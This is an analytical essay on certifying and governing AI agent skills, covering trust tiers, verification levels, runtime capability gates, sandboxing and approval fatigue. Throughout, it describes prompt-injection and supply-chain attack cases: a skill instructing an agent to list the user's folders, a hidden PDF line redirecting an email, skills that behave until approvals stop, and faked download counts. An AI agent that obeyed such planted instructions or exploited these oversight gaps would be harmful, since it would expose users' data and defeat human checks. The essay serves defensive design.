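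Most of the gap between 80% and 9.4% probably comes from what each team counted as a declaration. He and colleagues took the entire SKILL.md file as the description. Wu and colleagues took only the metadata, and counted the instructions in the body as part of what the skill does. If the invoice skill's header reads "totals monthly supplier invoices" and the body tells the agent to email the result, Wu and colleagues would record an undeclared capability, but He and colleagues would not. Wu and colleagues' 80% also includes capabilities that were declared but never used. The collections also differ, since about a sixth of the skills that He and colleagues studied came from Anthropic and OpenAI.

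The stricter reading matters more for a certificate, because a runtime can't enforce a permission stated only in prose.

Both studies have weaknesses. Two of the paper's own authors labelled the skills for He and colleagues, and each inspected all 4,556 in about nine working days, or about a minute per skill. Liu and colleagues needed 15 to 30 minutes per skill, so reviewers who spent only a minute probably missed some undeclared behaviour. They also agreed with the tool on all 1,106 skills that it rated as merely less detailed, which is surprising for such a fine judgement.

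Wu and colleagues had two people check 150 of their mismatches. Where both reached a view, between 87.7% and 97.5% of the cases supported the claim that the skill has the capability in question. But the check didn't cover the labels for intent. Under those labels, 18.9% of the classified mismatches are due to malice and 8.8% of all skills are malicious, about thirty times the share that manual confirmation usually finds. One cause may be a rule that classifies a credential combined with outbound web traffic as credential theft, because a legitimate skill that logs in to an online service also fits that pattern.

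In both studies, a common mismatch between a skill and its description is that the skill sends credentials over the network without disclosing it. Among the inconsistent skills that He and colleagues' tool caught, 51% read a credential and forwarded it to an outside service without mentioning it. In Wu and colleagues' data, undisclosed sending of credentials is the largest group, with 11,870 mismatches. So before certifying a typical skill, an examiner has to write a proper declaration instead of relying on the skill's own description. For most skills, this will mean adding things that an honest author left out.

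She also needs a vocabulary that names targets. The 29 capabilities in the audit have types but no destinations, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, so mailing the accountant and mailing a thief would count as the same capability. Metere's vocabulary attaches a path, host or channel to each entry, so containment in it would forbid the theft of the invoices, which containment in the audit's vocabulary would permit.

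### Reliability, and safety in one firm

A contained skill can still be useless. The invoice skill might read only the right folder and write only the right file, but get the total wrong whenever a supplier bills in euros. To certify that it works, an examiner has to run it on invoices with known totals and report how often it gets them right. The result depends on the model as well as the skill, since a weaker model may misread the same instructions.

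Whether the skill is safe at a particular firm depends on facts that no outside examiner has. The examiner doesn't know whether the firm keeps its invoices in the same folder as its payroll, whether its accountant checks the figures in the spreadsheet before paying, or whether it has installed a second skill that forwards new spreadsheets to a shared channel. The examiner can only list conditions, such as mail restricted to one address and a person approving each message, and the firm has to check that they hold.

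### Metere's four verification levels

Metere's scheme, published in May 2026, turns some of these claims into a field in the manifest. A skill's verification level takes one of four values:

| Level | What the signer vouches for | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| UNVERIFIED | Nothing about behaviour | None |
| DECLARED | The skill's side effects stay within its declared capabilities | An accepted signer has examined the contents |
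| TESTED | The same | Also a trial with hostile agents in which the audit check held |
| FORMAL | The same | A machine-checkable proof |

Metere calls FORMAL aspirational. He uses a short list of levels instead of a numerical score because an agent could argue its way up a continuous scale, and because an auditor can examine and revoke a discrete decision. The default is UNVERIFIED. The operator, or someone the operator appoints, sets the level before the session starts, and nothing can raise it while the agent is running. Each signer may attest only up to a set maximum level, and the runtime does not load a manifest that lists a higher one.

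The three upper levels all concern containment and differ in the evidence for it. None of them covers reliability, so a skill that always adds up the wrong column could be rated TESTED or even FORMAL. The manifest's only provision for safety in a particular setting is a classification label, which stops operators from loading skills above their clearance.

Metere's central thesis is that a runtime must not infer trust from a signature. Yet a runtime seems to do that at the DECLARED level, because he describes the attestation there as "the signer's professional reputation". The evidence is a trusted person's signed statement that she looked at the skill.

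Part of the conflict disappears if we distinguish signing a skill from signing a statement about it. An author who signs a skill confirms that the files are his. An examiner who signs a statement about a skill makes a claim that could be false, and her signature proves only that she made it. Metere's objection applies to authors' signatures, while DECLARED relies on examiners' signed statements. This distinction is consistent with his rule that a signature and a clearance check can't raise a skill above UNVERIFIED, and with his requirement that the operator choose whose attestations count.

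The objection still partly stands. Metere's manifest has one field for a signer and one signature over everything, so the format allows an author to examine his own skill. It also doesn't record what the examiner read or for how long. Competent people also disagree about this kind of question. Wu and colleagues had two annotators check 150 cases, and at least one annotator couldn't decide in 18.7% of them. Two annotators working with He and colleagues listed the security-relevant behaviours that 120 skill descriptions declare, and their detailed lists matched exactly for 78.3% of the descriptions.

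This matters because Metere's runtime stops asking a person to approve declared irreversible actions once a skill reaches DECLARED. The invoice skill's monthly email would go out without anyone reviewing it, based only on one examiner's statement. TESTED adds evidence and a check during the session but removes no further approvals for declared actions, so the scheme removes the most approvals for its weakest evidence. An operator could fix this by accepting DECLARED only for skills whose actions the runtime can undo, or by requiring separate signatures from the author and an independent examiner.

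### Skillware's bundle compared with Metere's manifest

Peilivanidis (2026), in *Don't Prompt Your Agents. Equip Them*, approaches the problem from the engineering side. His project, Skillware, replaces the loose SKILL.md folder with a bundle of five parts:

- a contract, which specifies the inputs, outputs, issuer and rules
- an effect, the Python code that does the work
- a directive, the prose that tells the model when to use the skill
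- an assurance part, a set of automatic tests
- a presentation file for catalogues

His example is a skill that checks a cryptocurrency wallet against a sanctions list. Its contract accepts only an address written as 0x followed by 40 hexadecimal characters, and specifies that the skill returns a yes-or-no answer, a risk score and a list of flags. If the model supplies anything else, the software rejects the call before the code runs.

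| | Metere's manifest | Skillware's contract |
|---|---|---|
| What the skill may touch | A list of capabilities with targets | Rules written in prose |
| Inputs and outputs | Not covered | Exact types |
| Who stands behind it | A key in the operator's trust root | A name, an organisation and a GitHub handle |
| Evidence | One of four levels | Tests included in the bundle |
| Model tested with | Not covered | Not covered |
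| Expiry date | None | None |

The two formats complement each other. Metere's manifest would limit what the invoice skill can access but would not cover totals. A Skillware contract would specify that the skill takes a folder and returns an amount of money, which gives a tester something to check. However, its limits on access would be sentences such as "never transmit private keys". A runtime can't check a tool call against such a sentence, so Skillware relies on the skill's own code to follow it, even though that code may not be trustworthy.

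The bundle's formal definition specifies a cryptographic identity for the issuer, but the sample contract contains no key or signature, so anyone could copy the issuer's details into their own bundle.

Skillware's tests also show less than its definition suggests. By that definition, the assurance part passes if and only if, for every permitted input, the output has the right type and the rules hold. A test suite tries a limited number of inputs, so it can show that this condition fails but not that it holds for every input. An output of the right type can still be wrong, as when a skill totals the wrong column and returns an amount of money. Because the tests run without a model, they can't show whether an agent would pick the right folder. Peilivanidis reports large gains from Skillware in his own benchmark of 23 models, but nobody outside the project has replicated them.

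### What a usable certificate would name

A certificate for the invoice skill that avoided these problems might look like this:

```
claim:         stays within declared capabilities
               (reliability and local safety not assessed)
content:       sha256 hash of every file in invoice-totals/
dependencies:  PDF library, exact version and hash
capabilities:  fs.read(invoice folder)
               spawn.proc(scripts/total.py)
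               fs.write.rev(summary spreadsheet)
               publish(mail, one address set at installation)
evidence:      full reading of all files; 40 test runs, logs attached
tested with:   model and version; runtime and version; sandbox on
author:        name and public key
examiner:      name and public key
issued:        2 November 2026
expires:       1 February 2027
```

The hash ties the claim to exact content. Metere pins a TESTED result to the hash of the manifest that passed, so any edit to the skill cancels the result. A hash of the folder doesn't cover what the skill fetches from elsewhere, and the ClawHavoc skills delivered their malware through such fetches. The certificate therefore has to pin each dependency too, and an examiner should refuse any skill that downloads code or instructions while it runs.

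The certificate lists each capability with its target, for the reasons the audit exposed. The mail address is the exception, because an examiner who certifies the skill for a thousand firms can't know their accountants' addresses. She can certify only that the skill sends mail to a single address, which each firm then fills in.

A certificate should name the model and the runtime, because the instructions in SKILL.md have no effect until a model acts on them, and products differ in how tightly they confine a skill. It should also name the model behind any automated check. When Wu and colleagues ran their detector with five different models, it caught between 54.5% and 86.4% of 44 real malicious skills, depending on the model. The sample is too small to rank the models reliably, but the results show that two certifiers using the same method with different models could reach different verdicts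 on the same files.

The certificate names the examiner and the author separately, each with a key, so that users can see whether anyone independent has examined the skill. It has two dates because it describes the skill at one moment, and the model, the libraries and the known attacks will change afterwards. Metere's manifest has no field for an expiry date, and adding one would require a new version of the format because his runtime rejects any field it doesn't recognise. If the operator stops trusting a signer while one of the signer's skills is running, Metere wants the runtime to remove the skill at its next permission check instead of letting it finish, but he says the mechanics of removing it mid-session need more work.

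## What do trust tiers allow, and how does a skill move between them?

A certificate for the invoice skill changes nothing until somebody decides what a certified skill may do. Four proposals published in 2026 each define four levels of permission, from looking to acting alone. They differ on whether the levels apply to a skill or a whole agent, and on who may move it between levels.

### The ladders, rung by rung

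In Tier 1, the lowest tier defined by Jiang and colleagues, the agent sees only a skill's name and description. In Tier 2, it loads the skill's instructions into its context window, where they may influence its reasoning. In Tier 3, the skill can act only if a person approves each action or the skill runs inside a constrained sandbox. Tier 4 removes the approvals, leaving only monitoring and permission limits set in advance. Untrusted skills should begin in Tier 1, and moving one to a higher tier requires an explicit decision backed by a check of its provenance.

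*The Agentic Company OS* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) proposes a "trust gradient" for companies that run agents every day. The header of each skill's file gives one of four levels. At *shadow*, the agent drafts actions but never executes them. At *assist*, a person approves each draft first. At *autonomous-sampled*, the agent acts and a person spot-checks a fraction of the results. At *full*, it acts freely, subject to a later audit. With the invoice skill at shadow, the agent would prepare the spreadsheet and the email but send nothing, and the bookkeeper could compare the agent's totals with her own.

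*The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026), a blog post from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body for computer security, names its tiers after job titles. An Intern reads data and writes reports but can't change records or send messages. A Junior recommends actions and carries them out only after a person approves. A Senior acts within set limits and notifies people afterwards. A Principal runs one domain by itself and passes unusual cases to people.

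| What happens | Jiang and colleagues | Larsen and Moghaddam | Cloud Security Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust attaches to | A skill | A skill | An agent |
| The agent sees only a name and description | Tier 1 | No such rung | No such rung |
| The agent reads or drafts but doesn't act | Tier 2 | Shadow | Intern |
| A person approves each action | Tier 3 | Assist | Junior |
| The agent acts and a person checks afterwards | Tier 4 | Autonomous-sampled | Senior |
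| The agent acts alone under audit or monitoring | Tier 4 | Full | Principal |
| What earns a step up | Reliable supervised runs, verified provenance | A person's decision | Five gates, including sign-off |
| What costs a step | One safety violation | A severe regression | A significant incident, for a Principal |

Two of the tiers in Jiang and colleagues' system cover the period before a skill does anything, which suits a package downloaded from a stranger. The other two systems each have two tiers for the period after approvals stop, which suits software that a company already knows and wants to give more work.

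*Agent Skills for Large Language Models* (Xu and Yan, 2026) starts with a skill's origin. People may have written the skill, a model may have learned it through reinforcement (training by reward), an agent may have discovered it while exploring a program, or a system may have composed it from other skills. Four verification gates, G1 to G4, then lead to four trust tiers, T1 to T4. A skill's tier sets its permissions by the principle of least privilege, which gives the skill only the access its task needs. Monitoring after deployment can change the tier.

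Metere cites this framework as concurrent work and acknowledges that it overlaps with his own. He claims his runtime goes further because it fixes a skill's verification level before the session starts, reconciles its log with what actually changed, and has no switch to turn off the approval step.

### Why reading is hard to separate from acting

Suppose the bookkeeper finds the invoice skill online and asks her agent to read it and judge whether it looks useful. She thinks of this as Tier 2. When the agent opens SKILL.md, the text enters the same context window as her request. The file includes an instruction to first list the contents of the user's documents folder "to check compatibility". The agent already has a tool for listing folders because she uses it for other work. The model chooses its next step based on everything in the window, so it may well call the tool. The runtime then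 receives an ordinary tool call from an agent that is allowed to make it.

Jiang and colleagues warn that this degrades Tier 2 into Tier 3 unless the runtime separates reasoning from action. The runtime would have to keep the agent in read-only mode while it loads instructions, and route tool calls through a separate approval channel.

The collapse can go further than they say. Tier 3 at least comes with approvals or a sandbox, whereas a skill that acts from Tier 2 gets whatever rules the session happens to have. If the bookkeeper has told her agent to stop asking about file operations, the unread skill is effectively in Tier 4 for those operations. A read-only mode that ends once the skill has loaded wouldn't help much, because the instructions stay in the context window and can influence the next task. It would be safer to read an unfamiliar skill in a separate session with no tools, then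 close that session.

Even Tier 1 carries some risk. Jiang and colleagues note that an attacker could use a skill's description to persuade the agent to load the skill at a higher tier. They conclude that the runtime must control every change of tier and ignore any claims in the skill's metadata.

In the Shadow and Intern tiers, "never executes" is true only if something outside the model refuses the call. Larsen and Moghaddam accept this, arguing that rules written in files the agent reads are easy to inspect but can't stop a model that has followed an injected instruction, so ordinary program code has to check the skill's level at the moment of action.

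### Trust in a skill, an agent or a publisher

Larsen and Moghaddam assign trust to each skill because one agent does jobs with very different risks. During a single phone call, their sales agent could run its lead-qualification skill at the full tier while its contract-negotiation skill stays at the shadow tier.

A ladder for whole agents can't express that difference. It also lets a new skill inherit trust that other work earned. If someone installs the invoice skill on an office agent that has worked for months as a Senior, the skill can act with Senior standing. None of the Cloud Security Alliance's five gates for promotion concerns newly installed skills, so an operator who uses this framework would need an extra rule, for instance that a new skill starts as an Intern whatever the agent's rank.

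Rating skills individually also misses how they interact. The invoice skill and a skill that forwards new spreadsheets to a shared channel might each deserve the full trust tier, but neither one's record would show what happens when an agent uses both.

None of these tier schemes bases trust on the publisher alone, although Xu and Yan start from provenance and Jiang and colleagues require it for their higher tiers. A publisher's reputation is useful mainly for deciding which skills are worth examining. ClawHavoc showed that a registry account proves little, and Metere rules out inferring trust from the registry a skill came from.

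Assigning one tier to a whole skill is still coarse for a package like the invoice skill, which mixes reversible and irreversible actions. Larsen and Moghaddam therefore exempt some actions from the ladder. Legal commitments, refunds above a threshold and hiring decisions always need a person, whatever the skill's tier. A small firm could put the email to its accountant on that list and let the rest of the skill run at the full tier.

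### Promotion and demotion

Jiang and colleagues want a tier to be "sticky". A skill that behaves reliably over multiple supervised runs may move up to Tier 4, and a single safety violation should move it back down. They don't say how many runs are enough.

In Larsen and Moghaddam's scheme, only a person may raise a skill's level, but a deterministic controller, a program that follows fixed rules and uses no language model, may lower it after a severe regression. Each change becomes a signed entry in a version history, so an auditor can see who raised the invoice skill to full and when. They leave open how a skill's results, good or bad, should otherwise change its level. To back out of using a skill, they advise a department to reset it to shadow, restore the previous version of its files and return to its old tools the same day. This works because the accounting and mail systems have remained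 the authoritative records throughout.

The Cloud Security Alliance is the most specific. An agent has to pass five gates at each promotion, for performance, security validation, business value, incident record and sign-off. Some of the requirements are:

| To become | Minimum time on the rung below | Accuracy | Security work added at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 2 weeks | Not applicable | Vulnerability assessment, configuration audit |
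| Senior | 4 weeks | Above 95% | Penetration testing |
| Principal | 8 weeks | Above 99% | Adversarial testing |

Every promotion also requires zero critical incidents, and the last one needs approval from a risk committee. An agent could go from Intern to Principal in 14 weeks.

A Junior's accuracy is measured as the share of its recommendations that people accept. An approver who has stopped reading the requests accepts all of them, so the agent meets the 95% requirement whether or not its recommendations are right. The Cloud Security Alliance itself lists approval fatigue among the main risks at this level, and Metere expects operators under load to approve every prompt. Agents with the least careful supervision would then be promoted fastest. A firm could guard against this by inserting a few recommendations it knows to be wrong and counting how many the approver rejects.

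Many users already promote skills with far less evidence. Xu and Yan describe an experiment by Schmotz and colleagues in which a user of a popular coding agent approved one harmless action for a task and chose "Don't ask again". The approval then carried over to closely related, harmful actions. The user had in effect promoted the skill after a single run, including for actions they had not reviewed.

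### What a clean record is worth

Suppose an operator reads "multiple" as thirty, and the invoice skill completes thirty supervised runs without a violation. If its true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)³⁰. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095.

Thirty clean runs are therefore compatible with a skill that fails almost one time in ten. To bring the bound below 1 in 10,000, the number of clean runs n has to satisfy

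n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0001) ≈ 29,956.

The invoice skill runs once a month, so it would take two and a half years to complete 30 runs and about 2,500 years to complete 30,000. A thousand firms could reach 30,000 together in 30 months, but only if they all used the same version with comparable models and reported their failures to one place.

How low the bound needs to be depends on how often the skill acts and how much harm a failure does. At a failure rate of 1 in 100, a skill that runs once a month would go wrong about once in eight years, which a small firm might accept. At 1 in 10,000, a skill that makes a thousand payments a day would go wrong about every ten days.

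The same formula gives the share of skills that a thirty-run rule would wave through:

| True failure rate | Chance of thirty clean runs |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 4% |
| 1 in 20 | 21% |
| 1 in 100 | 74% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 97% |

On its own, then, the promotion rule stops only very unreliable skills. Demotion improves it considerably. If any violation sends a skill back to supervision until it completes another thirty clean runs in a row, the percentages in the table also give the long-run share of its runs that are unsupervised. Unsupervised failures then make up p(1 − p)³⁰ of all its runs, which peaks at roughly 1.2 failures per hundred runs when p is about 3%. The rate stays low because skills that fail often spend little time unsupervised, while reliable skills cause few failures even when unsupervised. To hold the peak to 1 in 10,000, an operator would have to require about 3,700 clean runs,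 an eighth of the number needed under the bound alone.

These figures assume that somebody notices every violation. A runtime can detect a call to a forbidden address, but a wrong total looks like any other total. If a person checks one run in ten, as an operator might at autonomous-sampled, a skill will commit ten violations on average by the time one is caught and triggers a demotion. Missed errors also weaken the supervised record. If the bookkeeper catches only half of the mistakes, the bound after thirty apparently clean runs is about 19% instead of 9.5%. Demotion also doesn't undo the violation that triggered it, such as an email already sent or a payment already made.

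The Cloud Security Alliance's gates set a minimum time but no minimum number of actions. An agent that only handles monthly invoices could pass the four-week stage after one accepted recommendation, with an acceptance rate of 100%. It would need 59 acceptances in a row to show with 95% confidence that its true rate is above 95%, and 299 to show that it is above 99%. A minimum number of relevant runs would be a better condition than a minimum number of weeks, and a busy agent might meet it sooner.

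This arithmetic assumes that future runs come from the same process as past ones. That assumption can fail even when the author is honest. Thirty months of bills in dollars are no evidence of how a skill will handle its first bill in euros, and an update replaces the files that produced the record, so the count should restart with each version. A hostile author can break the assumption deliberately, with a script that behaves well until a certain date, for its first fifty runs, or until the approvals stop. No number of clean supervised runs can bound the failure rate of such a skill. A good record is evidence against carelessness but hardly any evidence against malice, so it can't replace reading the files or restricting what they can access.

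### Fixed levels and continuous scores

Metere prefers fixed levels because an agent could argue its way to a higher score on a continuous scale. For the same reason, he wants the runtime's settings grouped into a few named profiles instead of switches that can be combined freely.

The argument for finer gradations is that skills and circumstances vary more than four tiers can express. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) places skills along a continuous "governance gradient" according to their permissions, the sensitivity of the data, the system they act on and their past record. Its intermediate positions include skills that notify a person without waiting for approval, skills that act alone only during business hours, and skills that are autonomous only for some agent roles. These distinctions are useful, but an operator can write each one as a definite rule and check it without a numerical score.

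SkillFortify, the analyser that its sole developer presents in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, does compute a number. It rates a skill from 0 to 1 on four signals:

- provenance (P), which is 0 for an unsigned, anonymous package and 1 for one that a verified organisation has signed, with a reproducible build
- behaviour (B), which is 0 if static analysis detects a critical violation and 1 if it finds nothing
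- community (C), which combines usage, age, issue reports and reviews
- history (H), which is 0 for a skill with a record of security incidents and 1 for a clean one

With the default weights, the score is

T = 0.3P + 0.3B + 0.2C + 0.2H.

If a skill depends on others, SkillFortify multiplies its score T by the lowest score among those dependencies. An invoice skill scoring 0.9 that relies on a component scoring 0.6 ends up at 0.54. The result maps to one of four levels (unsigned, signed, community verified or formally verified), with boundaries at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Metere's scheme also has a short list of levels, but skills reach them differently.

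The developer proves that the score is monotone, meaning that better evidence on any signal never lowers it. That gives authors a reason to sign packages and fix flaws. But a weighted sum also lets strength on one signal make up for failure on another, with odd results at the extremes:

| Skill | P | B | C | H | Score | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New, anonymous, clean scan | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | Community verified |
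| Signed and popular, critical violation found | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | Community verified |
| Signed and popular, history of incidents | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | Formally verified |

The skill in the top row gets the label "community verified" although nobody has used it. The skill in the middle row would satisfy the paper's example policy, which admits skills rated "community verified" or higher to production. But SkillFortify reports the violation separately and can enforce capability limits alongside the score, so the skill might still fail to install. The skill in the bottom row keeps the highest level despite its incidents, whereas Jiang and colleagues would demote a skill for a single violation.

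The score also falls with age. By default it halves every 69 days without an update, so a perfect skill loses the top level after 29 days. When the author updates the skill, SkillFortify rates it again and the decay starts over. An invoice skill that needs no changes would keep losing points, while one that gets a trivial edit every month would stay near the top. This gets part of the risk backwards, because an update also introduces new, unexamined code.

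Metere's objection doesn't fit this kind of score exactly, because a program calculates the score and the agent has nobody to argue with. But outsiders can still change the inputs. Jiang and colleagues report that someone inflated the ranking of ClawHub's most-downloaded skill with 4,000 faked downloads. Under the default weights, a perfect community signal raises the score of an anonymous skill with a clean scan from 0.5 to 0.7.

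*After the Party* raises the broader problem that a single score merges answers to different questions. Provenance helps people find a skill, review evaluates its text, the host's policy limits what it can reach, and monitoring records what it did. None of these can replace another. A runtime can keep the four signals separate and let any one of them block a promotion. An incident or a critical finding would then cap the skill's level, however popular it was. Scores are better suited to sorting a review queue. A registry with two thousand alarms has to decide which skill a reviewer reads next, and a wrong order wastes time but grants no permissions.

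### Evidence that tiers reduce harm

Jiang and colleagues and Xu and Yan both present their trust tiers as proposals. Larsen and Moghaddam say they haven't yet benchmarked their design against the alternatives. The experiment they outline wouldn't isolate the effect of the trust gradient, because it varies how a company stores the information its agents read and how it feeds corrections back to them. Metere ran experiments comparing a hardened runtime with an unhardened one. They show what the checks catch, but not whether relaxing approvals tier by tier is safe.

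The Cloud Security Alliance describes an unnamed healthcare IT team that started an agent as an Intern after a near miss with an over-privileged automation, then promoted it to Junior. By the end of the first month, people were approving more than 95% of its recommendations unchanged. There was no comparison group, and the approval rate has the same weakness as the promotion gate it resembles. The company MassiveScale.AI hosts the full specification in its public repository and offers training and certification for it.

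A controlled test would give three groups of operators the same tasks and skills, with some of the skills secretly hostile. The first group would have to approve each irreversible action before it ran, the second would have no approval step, and the third would need fewer approvals as a skill moved up the trust tiers. Researchers would count the harmful actions that got through and the hours people spent on approvals. The comparison between the first and third groups matters most, because the case for relaxing approvals depends on how quickly people stop reading the requests.

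## How does the runtime enforce a tier when the agent acts?

A trust tier limits a skill only if something blocks the calls that the tier doesn't allow. Metere describes in detail how a runtime could block them, with one set of checks when it loads a skill and another each time the agent tries to act. The evidence that the design works comes from Metere himself.

### Seven checks at load time

When a session starts, and before the runtime reads any outside input, it takes every skill through seven steps:

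1. Read the manifest, and reject it if a mandatory field is missing or an unknown one appears.
2. Find the signer's key in the trust root, the operator's list of accepted keys.
3. Check the signature against the manifest and the contents.
4. Check that the skill's classification label is no higher than the signer may sign for.
5. Check that the label is no higher than the clearance of the person running the agent.
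6. Check that the signer has the authority to attest the verification level in the manifest.
7. Register the declared capabilities, tagged with that level, with the capability gate, the part of the runtime that rules on each call.

If a step fails, the runtime rejects the skill and logs the reason. Once all the skills have loaded, it freezes the set, so adding another requires a restart.

A small firm with no grades of secrecy would get little from steps 4 and 5, but step 2 would affect it a great deal because even an UNVERIFIED skill needs a signature from an accepted key. The bookkeeper couldn't load an invoice skill from a public marketplace until someone with authority over the trust root accepted the author's key or signed the skill. UNVERIFIED therefore means that a known party supplied the skill but nobody has vouched for its behaviour. Even this tier is stricter than installing a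 skill by copying a stranger's folder.

None of the seven steps compares the declaration with the scripts. A skill that declares access to the whole disk passes as easily as one that declares a single folder.

### Actions the runtime can undo

Metere's vocabulary has nine kinds of capability: reading files, writing files in a way the runtime can roll back, writing or deleting them in a way it can't, reaching a network host, calling a named tool, starting a program, posting to an external channel, transferring money, and changing the structure of a database. Operators can extend the list, and the runtime rejects a skill if it doesn't recognise one of the skill's capability names.

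The gate's behaviour depends mostly on whether an action is reversible. An action counts as reversible if the runtime can restore the object from a recent snapshot without anyone else's help. Emails, public posts and deletions on somebody else's server are irreversible. The runtime sends reversible actions through a transaction buffer, which holds the change in memory. The buffer commits the change if the operation succeeds and is logged, and otherwise rolls it back.

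The runtime can determine whether a write is reversible from the route it sent the call through, without working out from the command what will happen to the disk. A write is reversible if it passes through the buffer and irreversible otherwise, even if the resulting file is the same. In the invoice skill, the spreadsheet is therefore reversible if `total.py` returns its total and the runtime writes the file, but irreversible if the script writes the file itself.

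Metere doesn't classify starting a program as reversible or irreversible. Under his definition, it is irreversible whenever the program can change things outside the buffer, as `total.py` can. An unverified invoice skill would therefore need approval both to run its script and to send its email.

"Reversible" also refers only to the object itself. If the accountant has already paid a supplier from a wrong spreadsheet, restoring the old file doesn't bring the money back.

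### One email, traced through the gate

Suppose the agent has totalled October's bills and now wants to email the spreadsheet to the accountant. The manifest declares her address. Every irreversible call goes through four states:

- **Request.** The model produces a structured message with the operation, its arguments and the model's reasoning, and the runtime logs it.
- **Decide.** The runtime consults a broker, a component that the operator chose at set-up and that answers approve or deny. The log records the answer and which broker gave it.
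- **Execute.** If the answer is approve, the runtime sends the email and logs a success. If the mail server rejects the message, it logs an error instead.
- **Audit.** A shared request number links the records, so that somebody can later follow the call from start to finish.

A broker can deny every request, apply rules from a file the model can't reach, ask a person and treat silence as a refusal, or pass the decision to a remote service.

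At UNVERIFIED, if the broker asks a person for approval, the bookkeeper gets a prompt and the email waits for her answer. At DECLARED, TESTED and FORMAL, the call goes through the same four states and leaves the same kinds of record, but the broker approves it automatically because the manifest lists the address. The runtime also repeats the audit check between rounds, comparing its log with what has changed, and ends the session if the two don't match.

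Suppose a line hidden in a supplier's PDF causes the model to try to send the spreadsheet to a different address. Metere gives two incompatible rules for this case. In his threat model and his account of the vocabulary, the gate denies any capability that the manifest doesn't declare. In his account of the verification levels, an undeclared call goes to the broker, which may ask a person.

| Call | At UNVERIFIED | At DECLARED |
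|---|---|---|
| Email to the accountant | The bookkeeper decides | Goes out automatically |
| Email to an undeclared address, if the gate denies undeclared calls | Refused | Refused |
| Email to an undeclared address, if the gate refers them to the broker | The bookkeeper decides | The broker decides and may ask her |

For a skill with one recipient, denying undeclared calls is clearly better than asking a person about them, because the theft fails no matter how tired the bookkeeper is. But denial would stop many honest skills as published today. Among 6,061 marketplace listings with a readable header, Pandey and colleagues found that only 770 declared any tools, and 59% of those understated what the package could do. A workable compromise would be to ask a person about undeclared calls until an examiner has written a proper declaration, and to deny them after that.

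The choice matters even more for reading, because reading a file changes nothing and a gate built around reversibility would let it through. If the gate refers only irreversible calls to the broker, a hijacked invoice skill could open the payroll folder at any verification level without a prompt. It could then put the contents into the email to the accountant. The gate would not catch this, because the manifest allows that email and the gate checks only the capability and the target, not the content.

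### Why the runtime has to hold the tier

Only the runtime can reliably enforce a tier, provided that nothing the model produces can change the runtime's settings. The skill's own text can't enforce a tier, because its author is the person the tier is meant to restrain. The model can't do it reliably, because a hidden instruction in a supplier's PDF can redirect it.

Metere forbids the agent to alter a loaded skill without approval, because an agent could otherwise rewrite a verified skill and keep the permissions granted to the old version. An attempted edit counts as an irreversible action, and the log keeps a hash of the skill from before and after. An approved edit produces a new skill that somebody has to verify before the next session.

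Current agents mostly lack the information such a rule needs. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?*, read the source code of 11 open-source agents. When a tool call arrived, none could tell whether an argument came from the user or from a skill. The few that took a skill's origin into account used it to grant more permissions. Qwen Code automatically approves the tools listed in a skill's header, and OpenClaw has a setting that trusts any program bundled with an installed skill.

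The same gap affects Metere's design. His gate applies the verification level of whichever skill is "the active context", but he doesn't say how to determine which skill that is. Because instructions stay in the context window, an unverified skill the bookkeeper used earlier in the session can still influence the email that the DECLARED invoice skill sends without a prompt. A cautious runtime would apply the lowest level of any skill the model has read in that session.

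*Harnessing Agent Skills* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) generalises the division of labour into a pattern, drawn from 51 academic papers and the documentation of 36 agent systems. A skill may state what it needs, but one part of the runtime decides what the agent may do by weighing that statement against the rules of the operator, the workspace and the user. Another part enforces the decision on every route by which an action could happen. The paper separates the two because a correct decision is useless if an action can take a route where it isn't enforced.

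The same declaration can have different effects in different products. In Claude Code, tools listed in `allowed-tools` skip the approval prompt for the turn in which the skill starts. GitHub's Copilot CLI also treats the field as pre-approval, and its documentation shows an image-conversion skill that can pre-approve the whole command shell to run one script. Xia and colleagues tested the field in Deep Agents, an open-source runtime from LangChain, and found that it was included in the model's prompt but had no effect on enforcement.

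Their test also showed that a rule can block one way of changing a file and miss another. They protected a file with a rule against writing to it, then gave the agent a harmless reporting skill whose helper script could also overwrite that file. The rule stopped the agent's file-editing tool but not the script, which reached the file through the shell, as the product's documentation warns. When they required approval for every shell command, a refusal protected the file and an approval let the report through. They fixed the model's actions in advance, so the result reflects only the runtime.

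### How much one sandbox should enclose

A script acts through the operating system, so the gate can check only the call that starts it. A sandbox has to limit what the script does after that. An operator can put the sandbox around the whole session or around each skill, or set it by tier.

A sandbox around the session has to allow everything that any skill in it needs. If the invoice skill reads private bills and a research skill browses the web, the session can do both, even though neither skill needs to. Text on a hostile web page could then get the agent to send the bills to any site.

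A sandbox around each skill avoids this, but only if the model is separated too. Sandboxing the scripts doesn't help much when one model has read both skills' instructions and can act through either skill. Claude Code comes close to full separation by letting a user set up a helper agent with particular skills loaded and its own tool permissions. The main agent still reads whatever the helper returns, so a hostile instruction can travel back in the result.

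Setting the sandbox by tier is the easiest to administer, for instance with no network at all for skills nobody has read. But two skills in the same tier may need entirely different folders and hosts. It would be more precise to let the tier set a ceiling and the manifest narrow it. If D is the set of capabilities that a skill declares and P is the set that its tier permits, the sandbox allows only

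D ∩ P.

An invoice skill that declared access to the whole disk would then get no more than its tier permits, and a trustworthy one that declared access to a single folder would get only that folder.

According to Xia and colleagues, a skill in Claude Code can also remove tools, but only for the turn that invokes it, while its instructions can remain in the context afterwards. On the next turn, the model may still be following the skill but have the removed tools back.

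In practice, most users have no sandbox. None of the 11 agents that Wang and colleagues examined turns one on by default. One reason, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, is that sandboxing is safe but takes a lot of upkeep, since each new capability needs configuring.

### What happens when the runtime asks about everything

If the gate can't identify safe calls, asking a person to approve every call leads to what Anthropic calls approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Resilient Cyber relays an earlier figure of 93%.

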